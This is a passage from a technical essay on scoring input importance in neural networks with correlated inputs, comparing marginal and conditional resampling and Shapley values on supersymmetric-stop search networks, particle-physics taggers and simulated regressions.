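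In a neuron with only two inputs, this result is almost uninformative. The group contains every input, so resampling it compares two random outputs, and any neuron with a Gaussian output would score 1.128. Group scores become informative when there are other inputs to compare with. Take z = x₁ + x₂ + x₃, with x₁ and x₂ still identical and x₃ independent of them. The standard deviation of z is √5. Marginal resampling gives all three inputs the same score, 0.505, although the duplicated measurement produces four fifths of the variance. The group {x₁, x₂} scores 1.009, twice as much as x₃ and the same as x would score if the neuron were 2x + x₃.

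A group score, however, doesn't show which member the neuron uses, and someone has to choose the groups. *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (2021) recommends permuting groups when they are almost uncorrelated with each other, and refitting the model when they are not, for instance because some inputs belong to several groups. Within a group, credit can shift a lot between inputs while the group's importance stays the same. *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups* (2025) varied the correlation between two inputs, only one of which determined the target. The other input got almost no credit when the two were uncorrelated and half the credit when they were perfectly correlated. The importance of the pair stayed constant, apart from random noise.

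### Total-effect indices with dependent inputs

For independent inputs, the average squared change divided by 2σ_z² is the total-effect index. With correlated inputs and marginal resampling, the same calculation gives w_i²/σ_z². At ρ = 0.9, this is 0.263 for the weights (1, 1) but 5 for (1, −1). A share of the output's variance can't exceed 1, so the ratio can't be interpreted as one when the inputs are correlated.

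Conditional resampling makes the calculation correct, because the underlying identity requires only two independent draws of x_i with the other inputs held fixed. The index is then w_i²(1 − ρ²)/σ_z², which is 0.05 for weights (1, 1) and 0.95 for weights (1, −1).

Even this correct value has to be read differently here, because it leaves out whatever the input shares with the others. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (Iooss and Prieur, 2017) calls it the *independent* total index and distinguishes it from a *full* total index, which includes the shared part. For the linear neuron, the full index of x₁ is (w₁ + ρw₂)²/σ_z², which equals its first-order index. It is 0.95 for weights (1, 1) and 0.05 for (1, −1), the reverse of the independent index.

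The first-order index measures what x₁ contributes when it is learned first, and the total-effect index measures what it contributes when it is learned last. With weights (1, 1), knowing x₁ removes 95% of the variance of z, and adding it after x₂ removes only the last 5%. With (1, −1), x₁ alone gives almost no information about the difference, but learning it after x₂ removes nearly all of the variance. With independent inputs, the total-effect index is never smaller than the first-order index, but here it is nineteen times smaller for the first neuron.

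For a neuron that multiplies its inputs, the full indices can include so much of the variance that they no longer distinguish the inputs. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with dependent inputs* (2018) shows that for a product of two correlated Gaussian inputs, each input's full total index covers the entire variance. At ρ = 0.9, each input's independent total index is only 0.105.

*Shapley effects* divide the variance among the inputs by averaging over the orders in which one can learn them. They are never negative and always add up to 1, which Iooss and Prieur consider their main advantage. In the linear neuron, each input gets (0.95 + 0.05)/2 = 0.5 for both pairs of weights, so Shapley effects don't distinguish an input that duplicates its partner from one that is informative only alongside it.

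The word "marginal" has more than one meaning in this area. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) defines an input's "marginal importance" as the gain from using it alone, compared with a constant prediction. That is close to the first-order index but has little to do with marginal resampling, which keeps all the other inputs in place. The paper's "conditional importance" is the gain from adding an input after all the others, which does correspond to the conditional version here.

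### The dispute over the two distributions

Marginal resampling shows how the output responds when someone sets one input by hand, and conditional resampling shows what an input adds when the others are already known. Bladen and colleagues call the corresponding properties predictive sensitivity and model necessity, and don't favor either. Other researchers do favor one, mostly in debates about Shapley values for single predictions.

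That argument began with a substitution like the one Roxlo and Reece made. In 2017, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP, which defines the effect of hiding inputs through their conditional distribution. Their software drew the hidden values from the marginal distribution instead, which they justified as an approximation for independent inputs. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue that this approximation is the right quantity, and that trying to improve it with better conditional distributions makes it worse.

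The argument distinguishes an object's real properties from the numbers fed into the model. The properties may influence each other in complicated ways, but the numbers affect the output only through the model's formula. To find the effect of one number, one changes it and leaves the rest alone, as in an experiment. Changing a number by hand gives no information about the other inputs, so they keep their marginal distribution. This conclusion requires no assumption about how the real properties cause one another.

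Conditional Shapley values can credit an input that the function never uses. One example is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, where x₁ and x₂ are identical binary inputs, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. Because knowing x₂ is enough to know the output, the conditional Shapley value splits the credit equally, giving each input 1/4 when both are 1 and −1/4 when both are 0. The marginal Shapley value of x₂ is zero. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, treat this as a violation of an axiom they call Dummy, which requires zero credit for an input the model doesn't use. They also trained a linear model of diabetes progression on 442 patients. It used only three of its ten inputs, but the conditional values also credited the other seven. They warn that someone auditing a model for fairness could wrongly conclude that it uses a forbidden attribute.

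Janzing and colleagues also compared the two versions on simulated Gaussian data and smartphone motion data. They used linear models because the contribution of x_j is then supposedly obvious: its weight times its distance from the mean. The marginal values came much closer to this standard. But for a linear model, that product is the marginal Shapley value, so using it as the standard presupposes that the marginal version is right. The experiments do show how much the two versions differ on real measurements.

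As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recounts, Kjersti Aas, Martin Jullum and Anders Løland objected that marginal values rely on off-distribution points, which the model never receives, and can give highly correlated inputs implausibly large credit. The score of 5.642 for a neuron that only computes 2x is an extreme example. A defender of marginal values could reply that the neuron does have a weight of 10 on x₁. Both descriptions of the neuron are accurate, so the disagreement is about whether its behaviour away from the data counts.

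Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that this depends on the application, and test one case on each side. In the first, a logistic regression predicts which borrowers will default, and rejected applicants want to know what to change. The researchers ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, then set up to ten of them to the average, one after another. Following the marginal ranking reduced the predicted risk much more than following the conditional one, which sometimes pointed to features the model didn't use. The test somewhat favours the marginal ranking, since it changes each input without adjusting the others, whereas a real applicant who earns more may also borrow less. Still, the marginal values describe the bank's formula, which decides the outcome here.

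In the second case, the researchers used real measurements of gene activity from leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They then fitted a lasso regression, whose L1 penalty tends to keep one of several correlated genes and drop the rest. Conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal values did, because they gave some credit to correlated genes that the model had dropped. This advantage disappeared with an elastic net, which adds a penalty on squared weights and so spreads its weight over correlated genes. Its marginal values recovered the true genes about as well, and fitting it took seconds, while estimating the conditional quantities took six hours.

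Chen and colleagues show how correlated inputs share credit, using three inputs with weights 1, 2 and 3 that all equal 1 at the point to be explained. If the inputs are independent, they get 1, 2 and 3. If the second and third have a correlation of 0.9, their formula gives those two 2.45 and 2.55. The two inputs' conditional activation differences would stay in the ratio 2 to 3, because the factor √(1 − ρ²) multiplies both.

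### What carries over to activation difference

If a neuron ignores x₂, replacing x₂ leaves the output unchanged whichever distribution the replacement comes from, so conditional activation difference gives x₂ a score of exactly zero. Conditional Shapley values can credit an ignored input, which is the main objection to them. This happens because they include orders in which one learns the ignored input before the others, when it still carries information about them. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) confirms that the conditional Shapley value has this fault and the marginal one doesn't. Activation difference avoids it because it always keeps the other inputs in place, so it never scores an input while the others are unknown.

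Its conditional version has the opposite fault. It gives low scores to inputs that the neuron uses if other inputs duplicate them. In Janzing and colleagues' example, x₂ correctly scores zero, but x₁ also scores zero even though it is the only input the function uses. A physicist who removed every input with a low conditional score could discard both copies of an essential measurement.

Estimating the conditional distribution can also distort the two measures in different ways. Sundararajan and Najmi consider continuous data in which no value occurs twice. If only exact matches count, any single input identifies the whole data point, and conditional Shapley values give all inputs equal credit whatever the model does. Conditional activation difference would be zero for every input, because each point's only match is itself. Counting nearby values as matches avoids both results, but the attributions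 then depend on the tolerance. Sundararajan and Najmi got visibly different attributions with tolerances of 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations.

Recent work has not settled which version to use. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that recent releases of widely used software default to marginal sampling, and objects that this inflates the importance of correlated inputs. In the linear neuron, the marginal score is larger than the conditional one by a factor of 1/√(1 − ρ²), or 2.29 at ρ = 0.9. But with weights (1, 1), the marginal score is smaller than it would be if the inputs were independent, so whether it is inflated depends on what it is compared with. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* asks only that authors state which version they computed. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts compared several kinds of Shapley explanation and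 rated as clearest the one that draws every missing input independently, even though it produces the most off-distribution points.

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, criticize the conditional approach on different grounds. In their example, a doctor tests for diabetes by measuring blood glucose, but the patient has eaten breakfast. Glucose rises by 0.4 units per gram of carbohydrate and by 40 units if the patient has diabetes. Breakfast has no effect on whether someone has diabetes, yet conditional Shapley values credit a large breakfast as evidence against diabetes, because the breakfast could also explain high glucose. Martin and Haufe remove this credit by treating the other inputs as if someone had set their values, which requires knowing what causes what.

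The neuron in this example has opposing weights, because a good diabetes classifier should subtract 0.4 times the carbohydrates from the glucose reading. With the spreads that Martin and Haufe assume, carbohydrates have a marginal activation difference of 0.647, and their conditional score is also above zero. Both scores correctly reflect that the neuron needs the breakfast figure to correct the glucose reading, but neither is evidence that breakfast is related to diabetes.

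Retraining a network can also change the ranking. Two training runs on the same data could produce the neurons x₁ + x₂ and 2x₁, which have different marginal rankings. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), a preprint by independent researchers, proves that no ranking of strongly correlated inputs can reflect each individual model, stay the same across retraining and avoid ties. In its own survey of 77 public data sets, 68% had rankings that changed between runs. Switching to conditional Shapley values doesn't solve this when the inputs have equal effects. The preprint recommends averaging the scores of at least 25 models and accepting ties. That suits someone who wants to learn about the data, but the average can't show what a neuron in one of those models computes.

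## Networks that separate supersymmetric stops from top quarks

Roxlo and Reece scored networks whose nineteen inputs all describe one particle collision. These inputs depend on each other in ways that a single correlation can't express. Some have a fixed order by definition, most appear in a conservation law, and the data selection rules out certain combinations. The published scores don't account for these dependencies. How much that matters depends on the networks' task and inputs.

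### The physics problem

The Large Hadron Collider smashes protons together, and physicists search the debris for new particles. Supersymmetry is the hypothesis that every known particle has a partner, usually heavier. The partner of the top quark is the *stop*. In the model that Roxlo and Reece used, a stop decays into a top quark and a *neutralino*, a neutral particle that passes through the detector unseen.

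A top quark decays at once into a b quark and a W boson. The study covers events in which each W boson decays into a lepton (here an electron or a muon) and a neutrino, which also escapes. Stop pairs and ordinary top quark pairs therefore look alike. Both produce two leptons and two *jets*, the sprays of particles that quarks turn into, and the stop events differ only in containing two more invisible particles.

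Physicists infer the presence of invisible particles from an imbalance in momentum. Before the collision the protons have almost no momentum at right angles to the beam, so afterwards the transverse momenta of all the particles should add up to zero. The *missing transverse momentum*, or missing momentum for short, is minus the sum of the visible particles' transverse momenta. The azimuth φ, which is the angle around the beam, and the pseudorapidity η together give a particle's direction. The pseudorapidity is zero at right angles to the beam and grows as the direction approaches the beam. A *b-tag* marks a jet that probably came from a b quark. Masses and momenta are both in GeV. The top quark has a mass of about 173 GeV and the W boson about 80 GeV.

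Roxlo and Reece picked this problem because physicists had already worked on it for years, which let them compare the networks' strategies with known ones. A standard tool is the *stransverse mass*, m_T2. For a single W boson, one can combine the lepton and the neutrino into a transverse mass,

m_T² = 2 p_T(ℓ) p_T(ν) [1 − cos Δφ],

where Δφ is the azimuthal angle between them. This never exceeds the W's mass. With two neutrinos, only their total is measurable, so m_T2 considers every way of dividing the missing momentum between the two leptons and keeps the division that makes the larger of the two transverse masses as small as possible. For ordinary top pairs the result still stays below the W's mass, apart from measurement error. Neutralinos can push it higher.

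### Events, inputs and networks

All the events were simulated, with one program generating the collisions, a second turning the quarks into jets, and a third simulating the CMS detector. Top pairs make up most of the background, with contributions of around 10% from pairs of W bosons and from events with a single top quark and a W boson. Every event had to contain at least two leptons, at least one jet from a b quark and at least 50 GeV of missing momentum. Further cuts, taken from a CMS search, removed events in which the missing momentum lay along one of the leading jets, the two leptons had a combined mass below 20 GeV, or the leptons looked like the decay of a Z boson.

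The nineteen inputs describe the missing momentum and four visible objects: the two leptons with the highest transverse momentum and two jets, b-tagged where possible. Five inputs are the logarithms of the missing momentum and of the four objects' transverse momenta. Three more inputs for each object give its η, the absolute value of its φ (from 0 to π), and the sign of its φ. The angle φ is measured from the direction of the missing momentum, so its sign shows which side of that direction the object is on. The last two inputs are the jets' b-tags.

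The networks have eleven hidden layers, with 128, 64, 32, 16, 16, 8, 8, 4, 4, 2 and 2 neurons. Each hidden neuron passes its weighted sum through a *leaky ReLU*, which leaves positive values unchanged and multiplies negative ones by 0.1. The output neuron uses tanh, and every layer has a small L1 penalty on its weights. A label such as L2N12 means neuron 12 in the second hidden layer.

Roxlo and Reece trained a separate network for each of three pairs of masses:

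- A stop of 750 GeV and a neutralino of 1 GeV. The decay releases a lot of energy, so signal events often have far more missing momentum than top events. The difficulty is that such heavy stops would be rare.
- A stop of 350 GeV and a neutralino of 200 GeV. The difference is too small to produce a top quark, so the stop decays directly into a W boson, a b quark and a neutralino, with only about 65 GeV to spare.
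- A stop of 185 GeV and a neutralino of 5 GeV. The neutralino carries off so little momentum that the event is nearly identical to a top pair.

For the heavy stop, the network was trained on about 2 million signal events and 8 million background events. By a standard estimate, selecting events with this network would give a signal of 1.72 standard deviations, slightly better than the 1.56 from the best cut on m_T2 alone.

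### Steep and flat rankings

The table gives the six highest activation differences for the four neurons that Roxlo and Reece report. "Momentum" means the logarithm of an object's transverse momentum.

| Rank | L2N12, stop 750 GeV | L5N4, stop 750 GeV | L5N10, stop 350 GeV | Output, stop 185 GeV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | φ of lepton 2: 0.41 | Missing momentum: 0.57 | Missing momentum: 0.50 | φ of lepton 2: 0.55 |
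| 2 | Missing momentum: 0.35 | φ of lepton 2: 0.18 | φ of lepton 1: 0.30 | φ of lepton 1: 0.51 |
| 3 | φ of lepton 1: 0.27 | φ of lepton 1: 0.12 | φ of lepton 2: 0.27 | η of lepton 2: 0.51 |
| 4 | Momentum of lepton 2: 0.17 | Momentum of lepton 2: 0.10 | Momentum of jet 1: 0.24 | Missing momentum: 0.45 |
| 5 | Momentum of lepton 1: 0.11 | Momentum of lepton 1: 0.10 | Momentum of jet 2: 0.23 | η of lepton 1: 0.44 |
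| 6 | φ of jet 1: 0.02 | η of lepton 2: 0.06 | η of jet 2: 0.22 | Momentum of lepton 2: 0.44 |

In L2N12 the score falls from 0.11 to 0.02 between the fifth input and the sixth, so Roxlo and Reece studied only the top five of the nineteen inputs. This saves a lot of work in their next step, which examines inputs in pairs and triples. Nineteen inputs have 171 pairs and 969 triples, whereas five have ten of each. The five also make physical sense, because L2N12's output follows m_T2 fairly well, and m_T2 depends only on the missing momentum and the two leptons.

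L5N4, three layers later, depends mainly on the same five inputs, but the gap between these and the remaining inputs is smaller. Roxlo and Reece therefore also looked at the leptons' η, and found that the neuron responds most strongly when both leptons lie close to the beam.

L5N10 has no such gap. Its remaining thirteen scores run from 0.20 down to 0.06, and below the top input consecutive scores never differ by more than 0.03, so any cut-off would be arbitrary. (The printed list includes the sign of jet 2's φ twice, with scores of 0.12 and 0.07; one of these presumably belongs to jet 1.) Roxlo and Reece started with the top three inputs, then plotted several others against the missing momentum. They found complicated patterns whose physical meaning they couldn't always explain, and left a fuller study of the neuron to others.

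For the output at 185 GeV, the top six scores range from 0.55 to 0.44, which gives little reason to stop at six. Roxlo and Reece mostly limited their analysis to those six inputs, while noting that others contribute. They needed some of the other inputs to understand the top six.

### From a shortlist to a pattern

A score measures how much an input matters, but not which of its values raise the output. To find those values, Roxlo and Reece used *activation maximisation*. The method starts from random input values and repeatedly adjusts all the inputs slightly in the direction that raises the neuron's output fastest, until the output passes a threshold. Repeating this from many random starts produces a large population of artificial events. An input that hardly affects the neuron stays close to its starting value, so its histogram keeps its original shape. Inputs that matter cluster at the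 values that produce a high output.

For L2N12 the artificial events gather where the missing momentum is large and the leptons have high momentum and both point away from the missing momentum. This simple pattern has a physical explanation. Suppose both leptons point exactly opposite the missing momentum P and each has transverse momentum p. Then m_T2 is √(2pP), the smallest value the larger transverse mass can take over all ways of dividing P between the leptons. With p = 50 GeV, m_T2 stays below the W's mass only if P is less than about 65 GeV. A top pair with its leptons in this position therefore can't have much missing momentum, but a stop pair can.

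The histograms' sharp edges come from the chosen threshold, and the neuron's response rises smoothly across them. Roxlo and Reece demonstrate this on a toy network that finds the sign of the product of two numbers. Two of its early neurons compute roughly x + y and y − x, but their histograms look like corners cut off by a diagonal line.

To check that the patterns describe the neuron, they built a deliberately crude formula they call a *caveman variable*. They made histograms of the artificial events for single inputs, pairs and triples, kept up to twenty of each kind, and found the clusters in them. They then fitted a simple function to each cluster that is roughly 1 inside the cluster and 0 outside. The caveman variable is a weighted sum of these functions, with weights fitted to the neuron's activation.

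The caveman variable, which uses only the five top inputs, reproduced L2N12 reasonably well on the simulated events, and even a version without the pairs and triples did fairly well. This is good evidence that the five inputs are enough for a rough description of the neuron. It isn't evidence for their order, because the formula contains all five and gets its weights from a separate fit. The variable would have been the same if the scores had put the missing momentum first and lepton 2's φ third. The result also doesn't show that all five are necessary, which would take a comparison with formulas that leave one out.

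The caveman variable for L5N10 separated signal from background less well than the neuron did, as the flat ranking suggested it would. The top three inputs still gave a useful summary of the network. The sum of the two leptons' φ and the logarithm of the missing momentum roughly reproduced the network's output, but it separated signal from background less well. The network accepts events with either very large missing momentum or leptons that point away from the missing momentum. Roxlo and Reece attribute this to *initial-state radiation*, an extra jet that the colliding protons emit before the stops form. The stops recoil against the jet, which raises the missing momentum and makes the leptons less likely to point away from it.

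At 185 GeV the shortlist of six top inputs was misleading because it left out the signs of φ. Earlier theoretical work had shown that stop pairs this light differ from top pairs mainly because stops have no spin, so their leptons more often end up on opposite sides of the beam. But the histograms of the two φ inputs showed that the network also accepted leptons at small, equal φ, which seemed to put them close together. The signs showed that at smaller φ the network favors events with lepton 1 on one side of the missing momentum and lepton 2 on the other. Since the angles are also equal, the leptons are far apart and about equally far from the missing momentum. Roxlo and Reece hadn't expected the equal distances, but they checked the simulated events and found that the ratio of signal to background was indeed high there.

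So an input with a middling score can be essential for interpreting one with a high score. The encoding makes this more likely, because it splits each direction between two inputs, φ and its sign. Changing the sign moves a lepton to the opposite side of the beam if φ is 90°, but hardly moves it if φ is near 0° or 180°. Replacing both inputs together would give the direction a single score.

### Events that cannot happen

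Roxlo and Reece's description of the data shows that the independence approximation fails for these inputs. The table lists events that marginal resampling can create but that rarely or never occur in the simulation.

| Input replaced | Event this can create | Why the data lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum of lepton 2 | A second lepton with more momentum than the first | Lepton 1 is by definition the one with more |
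| φ or η of a lepton | Two electrons with the combined mass of a Z boson | The selection removes such events |
| φ or η of a lepton | Jets matched to the wrong leptons | Preparing the data would have swapped the jets |
| Missing momentum | 300 GeV of missing momentum with only slow particles to balance it | The transverse momenta must add up to zero |
| Sign of an object's φ | All four visible objects on one side of the missing momentum | The sideways momenta must also cancel |
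| Missing momentum, in a top event | An m_T2 far above the W's mass | Two neutrinos from W decays can't produce it |

Resampling probably violates the lepton ordering often. If the two leptons' momenta were independent before sorting, a randomly chosen second lepton would have more momentum than the first one time in six, whatever their distribution. In real collisions the momenta aren't independent, so the true rate will differ.

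Resampled events still satisfy cuts on a single input, because every replacement value comes from an event that passed them. For instance, no resampled event has less than 50 GeV of missing momentum. But resampling can violate cuts that combine inputs. Two electrons with transverse momenta of 60 and 45 GeV, the same η, and an azimuthal angle of 60° between them have a combined mass of 52 GeV, and the event passes. If a new φ widens the angle to 120°, the mass rises to 90 GeV, close to that of a Z boson, and the selection would have removed the event.

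Resampling can also break the jet-matching rule. To choose jet 1, Roxlo and Reece try both ways of pairing jets with leptons, compute the combined mass of each pair, and keep the pairing whose heavier pair has the smaller mass. Moving one lepton can reverse that choice, leaving the resampled event's jets in an order that never occurred in training.

Conservation of momentum links thirteen of the nineteen inputs: the five momenta, the four φ and their signs. If an event contained nothing but the four visible objects, the missing momentum would be

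P = −Σ p_i cos φ_i,

and the components at right angles to it, p_i sin φ_i with the signs included, would add up to zero. Real events contain other particles, which also count towards the missing momentum, so the four objects restrict it without fixing it. Roxlo and Reece make use of this link themselves. When both jets have b-tags, they estimate the momentum of the initial-state jet by adding up the missing momentum and the four visible objects and taking whatever fails to cancel. By this estimate, replacing a lepton's momentum in such an event changes the initial-state jet too, although nothing in the event has emitted a different one. That is awkward for a network whose strategy seems to depend partly on initial-state radiation.

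The missing momentum and the lepton angles are at or near the top of every ranking, so the dependence between them is the most relevant to the scores. Roxlo and Reece plot the missing momentum separately for events with leptons in different positions. In the top background, the missing momentum is typically much larger when both leptons lie within 60° of it than when both point more than 120° away. The same pattern appears for the 185 GeV stop, which closely resembles the background, and more weakly for the 350 GeV stop. For the 750 GeV stop, the missing momentum is large wherever the leptons point.

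### What this does to the scores

L2N12 responds to large missing momentum combined with leptons that face away from it. Top events almost never contain this combination, but marginal resampling creates it. Consider a top event with two 50 GeV leptons opposite 60 GeV of missing momentum. Replacing the missing momentum with a value of 200 GeV raises m_T2 from 77 to 141 GeV, and the neuron's activation should rise steeply. That jump counts towards the score of the missing momentum, even though no top pair could have produced the altered event. Similar jumps occur when resampling changes a lepton angle in an event with large missing momentum.

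The published scores may be too high, but there are effects in both directions. If Roxlo and Reece scored the neuron on the same mix of events they trained it on, a fifth of the events were signal, and the combination does occur in those. The standard deviation in the denominator is also hard to predict. In the background, large missing momentum and leptons that face away from it tend not to occur together. This limits how much the neuron's output varies and so raises the scores, as in the earlier example of a neuron that subtracts two correlated inputs. The signal events add large outputs, which increase the standard deviation and lower the scores. Roxlo and Reece report no conditional recomputation, so neither the size nor the direction of the error is known for any input.

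A marginal score can be too low, but for any neuron and any inputs it is at least half the conditional score. To see why, take an event and draw two replacement values for an input, one conditionally and one marginally. Replacing the original value with the conditional one changes the output by at most the change from the original to the marginal value plus the change from the marginal to the conditional value. On average, each of these two changes is the same size, which is the marginal score before division by σ_z.

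For L2N12, the fourteen inputs that Roxlo and Reece dropped have marginal scores of 0.02 or less, so their conditional scores can't exceed about 0.05, allowing for rounding. Treating the inputs as independent therefore didn't hide an important one among those fourteen, at least by the paper's own definition of importance.

No such limit exists in the other direction, so an input can have a high marginal score and a conditional score near zero. The missing momentum might be an example. In an event with few other particles, the four visible objects nearly determine it, so conditional resampling would return almost the original value every time. Roxlo and Reece's formula, as written, could then give a very low score to the quantity that physicists consider the main sign of a stop. Their approximation may well have been more useful than their definition for finding out which inputs a network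 uses.

The order of the top inputs is much less certain than which inputs they are. If L2N12 were linear and its inputs Gaussian, conditional resampling would multiply each input's score by √(1 − R²), where R² is the share of that input's variance that the other inputs predict. Lepton 2's φ, which scores 0.41, would rank below the missing momentum, which scores 0.35, if the other inputs predicted 27% of the variance of φ and none of that of the missing momentum. In L5N4, the missing momentum scores 0.57 and φ scores 0.18. If the score of φ stayed the same, reversing that order would require the other inputs to predict about 90% of the missing momentum's variance, which is possible given the conservation of momentum.

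The published scores alone are weak evidence about dependence between the inputs. None is above 0.57, far below the limit of 1.155 for independent inputs, so comparing them with that limit misses dependences that certainly exist. The sum of the squared scores is a little more informative. If a neuron adds up separate functions of independent inputs, this sum is at most 4/3, because each squared score is at most 4/3 times the input's total-effect index and the indices of such a neuron add up to 1. The six scores listed for the output at 185 GeV already give 1.41, so the output depends on combinations of inputs, or the inputs are dependent, or both. The physics suggests both. For L2N12 the sum is only about 0.41, compared with 1.273 for a linear neuron with independent Gaussian inputs. Such a low sum could come from a neuron that is usually quiet and occasionally very active, or from inputs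 that tend to push the output the same way.

### Correlated inputs in other particle-physics networks

No later physics study appears to have used activation difference in this form. Several have applied related scores to inputs that overlap at least as much, and some retrained their networks to see the effect of the overlap.

Khot, Neubauer and Roy (2022), in *A Detailed Study of Interpretability of Deep Neural Network based Top Taggers*, examined networks that recognise jets from top quarks. They scored each input by replacing it with its average value, or with zero, and measuring how much worse the network separated those jets from others. One network received the jet's mass, its transverse momentum and twenty *subjettiness* variables, which measure how well a given number of axes accounts for the particles in the jet. Two of the subjettiness variables ranked above the jet mass, although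 each was almost perfectly correlated with another variable that also ranked near the top. The ranking looked suspicious because earlier work had found that adding the mass improves such networks considerably.

Khot and colleagues then trained a new network without most of the near-duplicates, which reduced the inputs from 22 to nine. It performed almost as well, and the jet mass was now among its three most important inputs. They don't conclude that the original scores were wrong, since the first network did rely on the near-duplicates and would have made worse predictions if someone had tampered with them. But the near-duplicates' high scores didn't mean that these inputs contributed information of their own.

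Near-duplicates can also score low. *Neutral Current Neutrino Interactions at FASERν* (2020) reports permutation importances for a network that classifies neutrino events. Two of its angular variables are clearly related to event type, but both score low because they carry the same information, and shuffling one leaves the other intact. The two outcomes are compatible because marginal scores depend on how a network divides its weight between near-duplicates.

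*Boosted decision trees in the era of new physics* (2021) describes a more extreme version of the problem. If two inputs are very similar and one is always slightly more useful, a decision tree keeps choosing that one, and the other ranks near the bottom unless the first is removed. The study is similar to the stop search. It looks for the supersymmetric partners of muons in events with two muons and missing momentum. Permutation importance selected mainly momentum variables, while Shapley values also selected several φ angles. An activation difference computed for the same model could have favoured either list, since it measures neither the loss of accuracy nor an average over subsets of inputs.

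The most direct parallel to Roxlo and Reece's approximation is in Vent, Winterhalder and Plehn (2025), *The Physics Behind ML-based Quark-Gluon Taggers*. They trained networks to distinguish jets started by quarks from those started by gluons, and explained the predictions with kernel SHAP, which also replaces the conditional distribution with the marginal one. Gluon jets contain more particles and are wider than quark jets, yet in a network with four inputs, a narrow width counted as evidence for a gluon.

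Vent and colleagues blame the explanation method, because it varies the width independently of the number of particles. That may be too harsh, since they also write that the network correctly learned to treat a narrow jet with many particles as a gluon jet. If so, a narrow width does push the prediction towards gluons when the number of particles stays high, and the marginal score describes the network accurately, though it doesn't describe how width relates to jet type in the data.

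To fix this, they replaced the width with a ratio constructed to be nearly uncorrelated with the number of particles. The new input behaved as expected, and the network's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random quark jet above a random gluon jet, rose slightly, from 0.863 to 0.872. The rankings also depended on which other inputs were present. A measure of how the jet's energy is spread out ranked first among the original four inputs, but with a larger set of correlated inputs, the number of particles ranked above it and the direction of its effect reversed. With three nearly uncorrelated inputs, the number of particles ranked first, which agreed with a separate analysis of a larger network's internal representation.

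Someone could try the same with the stop networks, for instance by replacing the missing momentum with the part of it that the leptons and jets don't predict. The scores would be easier to interpret, but they would belong to a new network. Correcting L2N12's scores would still require resampling its own inputs differently. Removing linear correlations also doesn't make inputs independent. For example, it wouldn't remove the rule that lepton 1 has more momentum than lepton 2.

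Another approach is to score relations between inputs directly. *Identifying the relevant dependencies of the neural network response on characteristics* (2018), which appeared a month before Roxlo and Reece's paper, ranks single inputs and pairs of inputs in the same list. In a network with thirty inputs, the most influential item was a pair consisting of a mass calculated from two particles and the ratio of their transverse momenta. The mass alone ranked tenth. In the 185 GeV network, a ranking of pairs might have listed a lepton's φ and its sign together from the start.

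## Simulated regressions where the true importance is known

Nobody knows how much the missing momentum matters to a stop network, so we can't check the published scores against a true value. Statisticians avoid this problem by simulating data from a formula they choose, training a model on the data, and comparing the model's scores with the formula. Hooker and Mentch did this for permutation importance in *Please Stop Permuting Features* (2019). The revised version, written with Siyu Zhou and published in a journal in 2021 as *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, uses the same formula.

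### Ten inputs with known weights

The formula is a weighted sum of ten inputs plus noise:

y = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + 0·x₆ + 0.5x₇ + 0.8x₈ + 1.2x₉ + 1.5x₁₀ + ε.

Each input is uniform between 0 and 1, and the noise ε has a standard deviation of 0.1. The inputs are independent except for x₁ and x₂, which follow a *Gaussian copula*. Drawing two Gaussian numbers with correlation ρ and replacing each with its percentile makes both inputs uniform but keeps them dependent on each other.

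Hooker and Mentch drew 2,000 observations with ρ = 0 or 0.9. On each data set they trained a random forest (the average of many decision trees), a neural network with one hidden layer of 20 neurons, and a linear regression. They ranked the inputs by permutation importance, repeated the simulation 50 times and averaged the ranks.

With ρ = 0, all three kinds of model ranked the inputs in the order of their coefficients, with x₁ through x₅ tied. With ρ = 0.9, the forests and neural networks ranked x₁ and x₂ above x₃, x₄ and x₅, although all five have the same coefficient. They often ranked x₁ and x₂ above x₉ too, which has a coefficient of 1.2. The linear regressions kept the correct order.

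Shuffling correlated inputs is therefore not enough to upset the ranking. The model must also be flexible enough to differ from the true formula where it has no data. Activation difference behaves the same way on the formula itself, as we can work out exactly. Marginal resampling moves a uniform input by 1/3 on average. Conditional resampling at ρ = 0.9 moves x₁ or x₂ by only 0.140. Dividing by the standard deviation of the weighted sum gives these scores:

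| Input | Coefficient | Marginal, ρ = 0 | Marginal, ρ = 0.9 | Conditional, ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ | 1 | 0.373 | 0.343 | 0.144 |
| x₃, x₄ and x₅ | 1 | 0.373 | 0.343 | 0.343 |
| x₆ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₇ | 0.5 | 0.187 | 0.171 | 0.171 |
| x₈ | 0.8 | 0.298 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| x₉ | 1.2 | 0.448 | 0.411 | 0.411 |
| x₁₀ | 1.5 | 0.560 | 0.514 | 0.514 |

The correlation increases the spread of the sum, which lowers every marginal score by 8% but doesn't change their order. Under conditional resampling, x₁ drops below x₇, even though x₁'s coefficient is twice as large. So if the coefficients define true importance, marginal resampling would rank a perfect model's inputs correctly and conditional resampling would not.

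### Predictions where there are no data

A second simulation shows what goes wrong in a learned model. Here y is x₁ plus a little noise, and x₂ does not affect y but has a correlation of 0.9 with x₁, again through a Gaussian copula. Hooker and Mentch trained a random forest on 200 such points and repeated this 100 times.

The data lie close to the diagonal of a square, but the shuffled points fill the whole square. Fewer than 1 in 10,000 draws from the data have x₁ in its top fifth and x₂ in its bottom fifth, compared with 4% of the shuffled points.

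A forest's prediction in that corner depends on how its trees divide the square. Each tree cuts the square into rectangles and predicts the average y of the training points in each one. A rectangle that covers the empty corner has to extend to the diagonal to contain any points. In some trees it extends to where both inputs are high, and in others to where both are low. The forest averages the trees' predictions.

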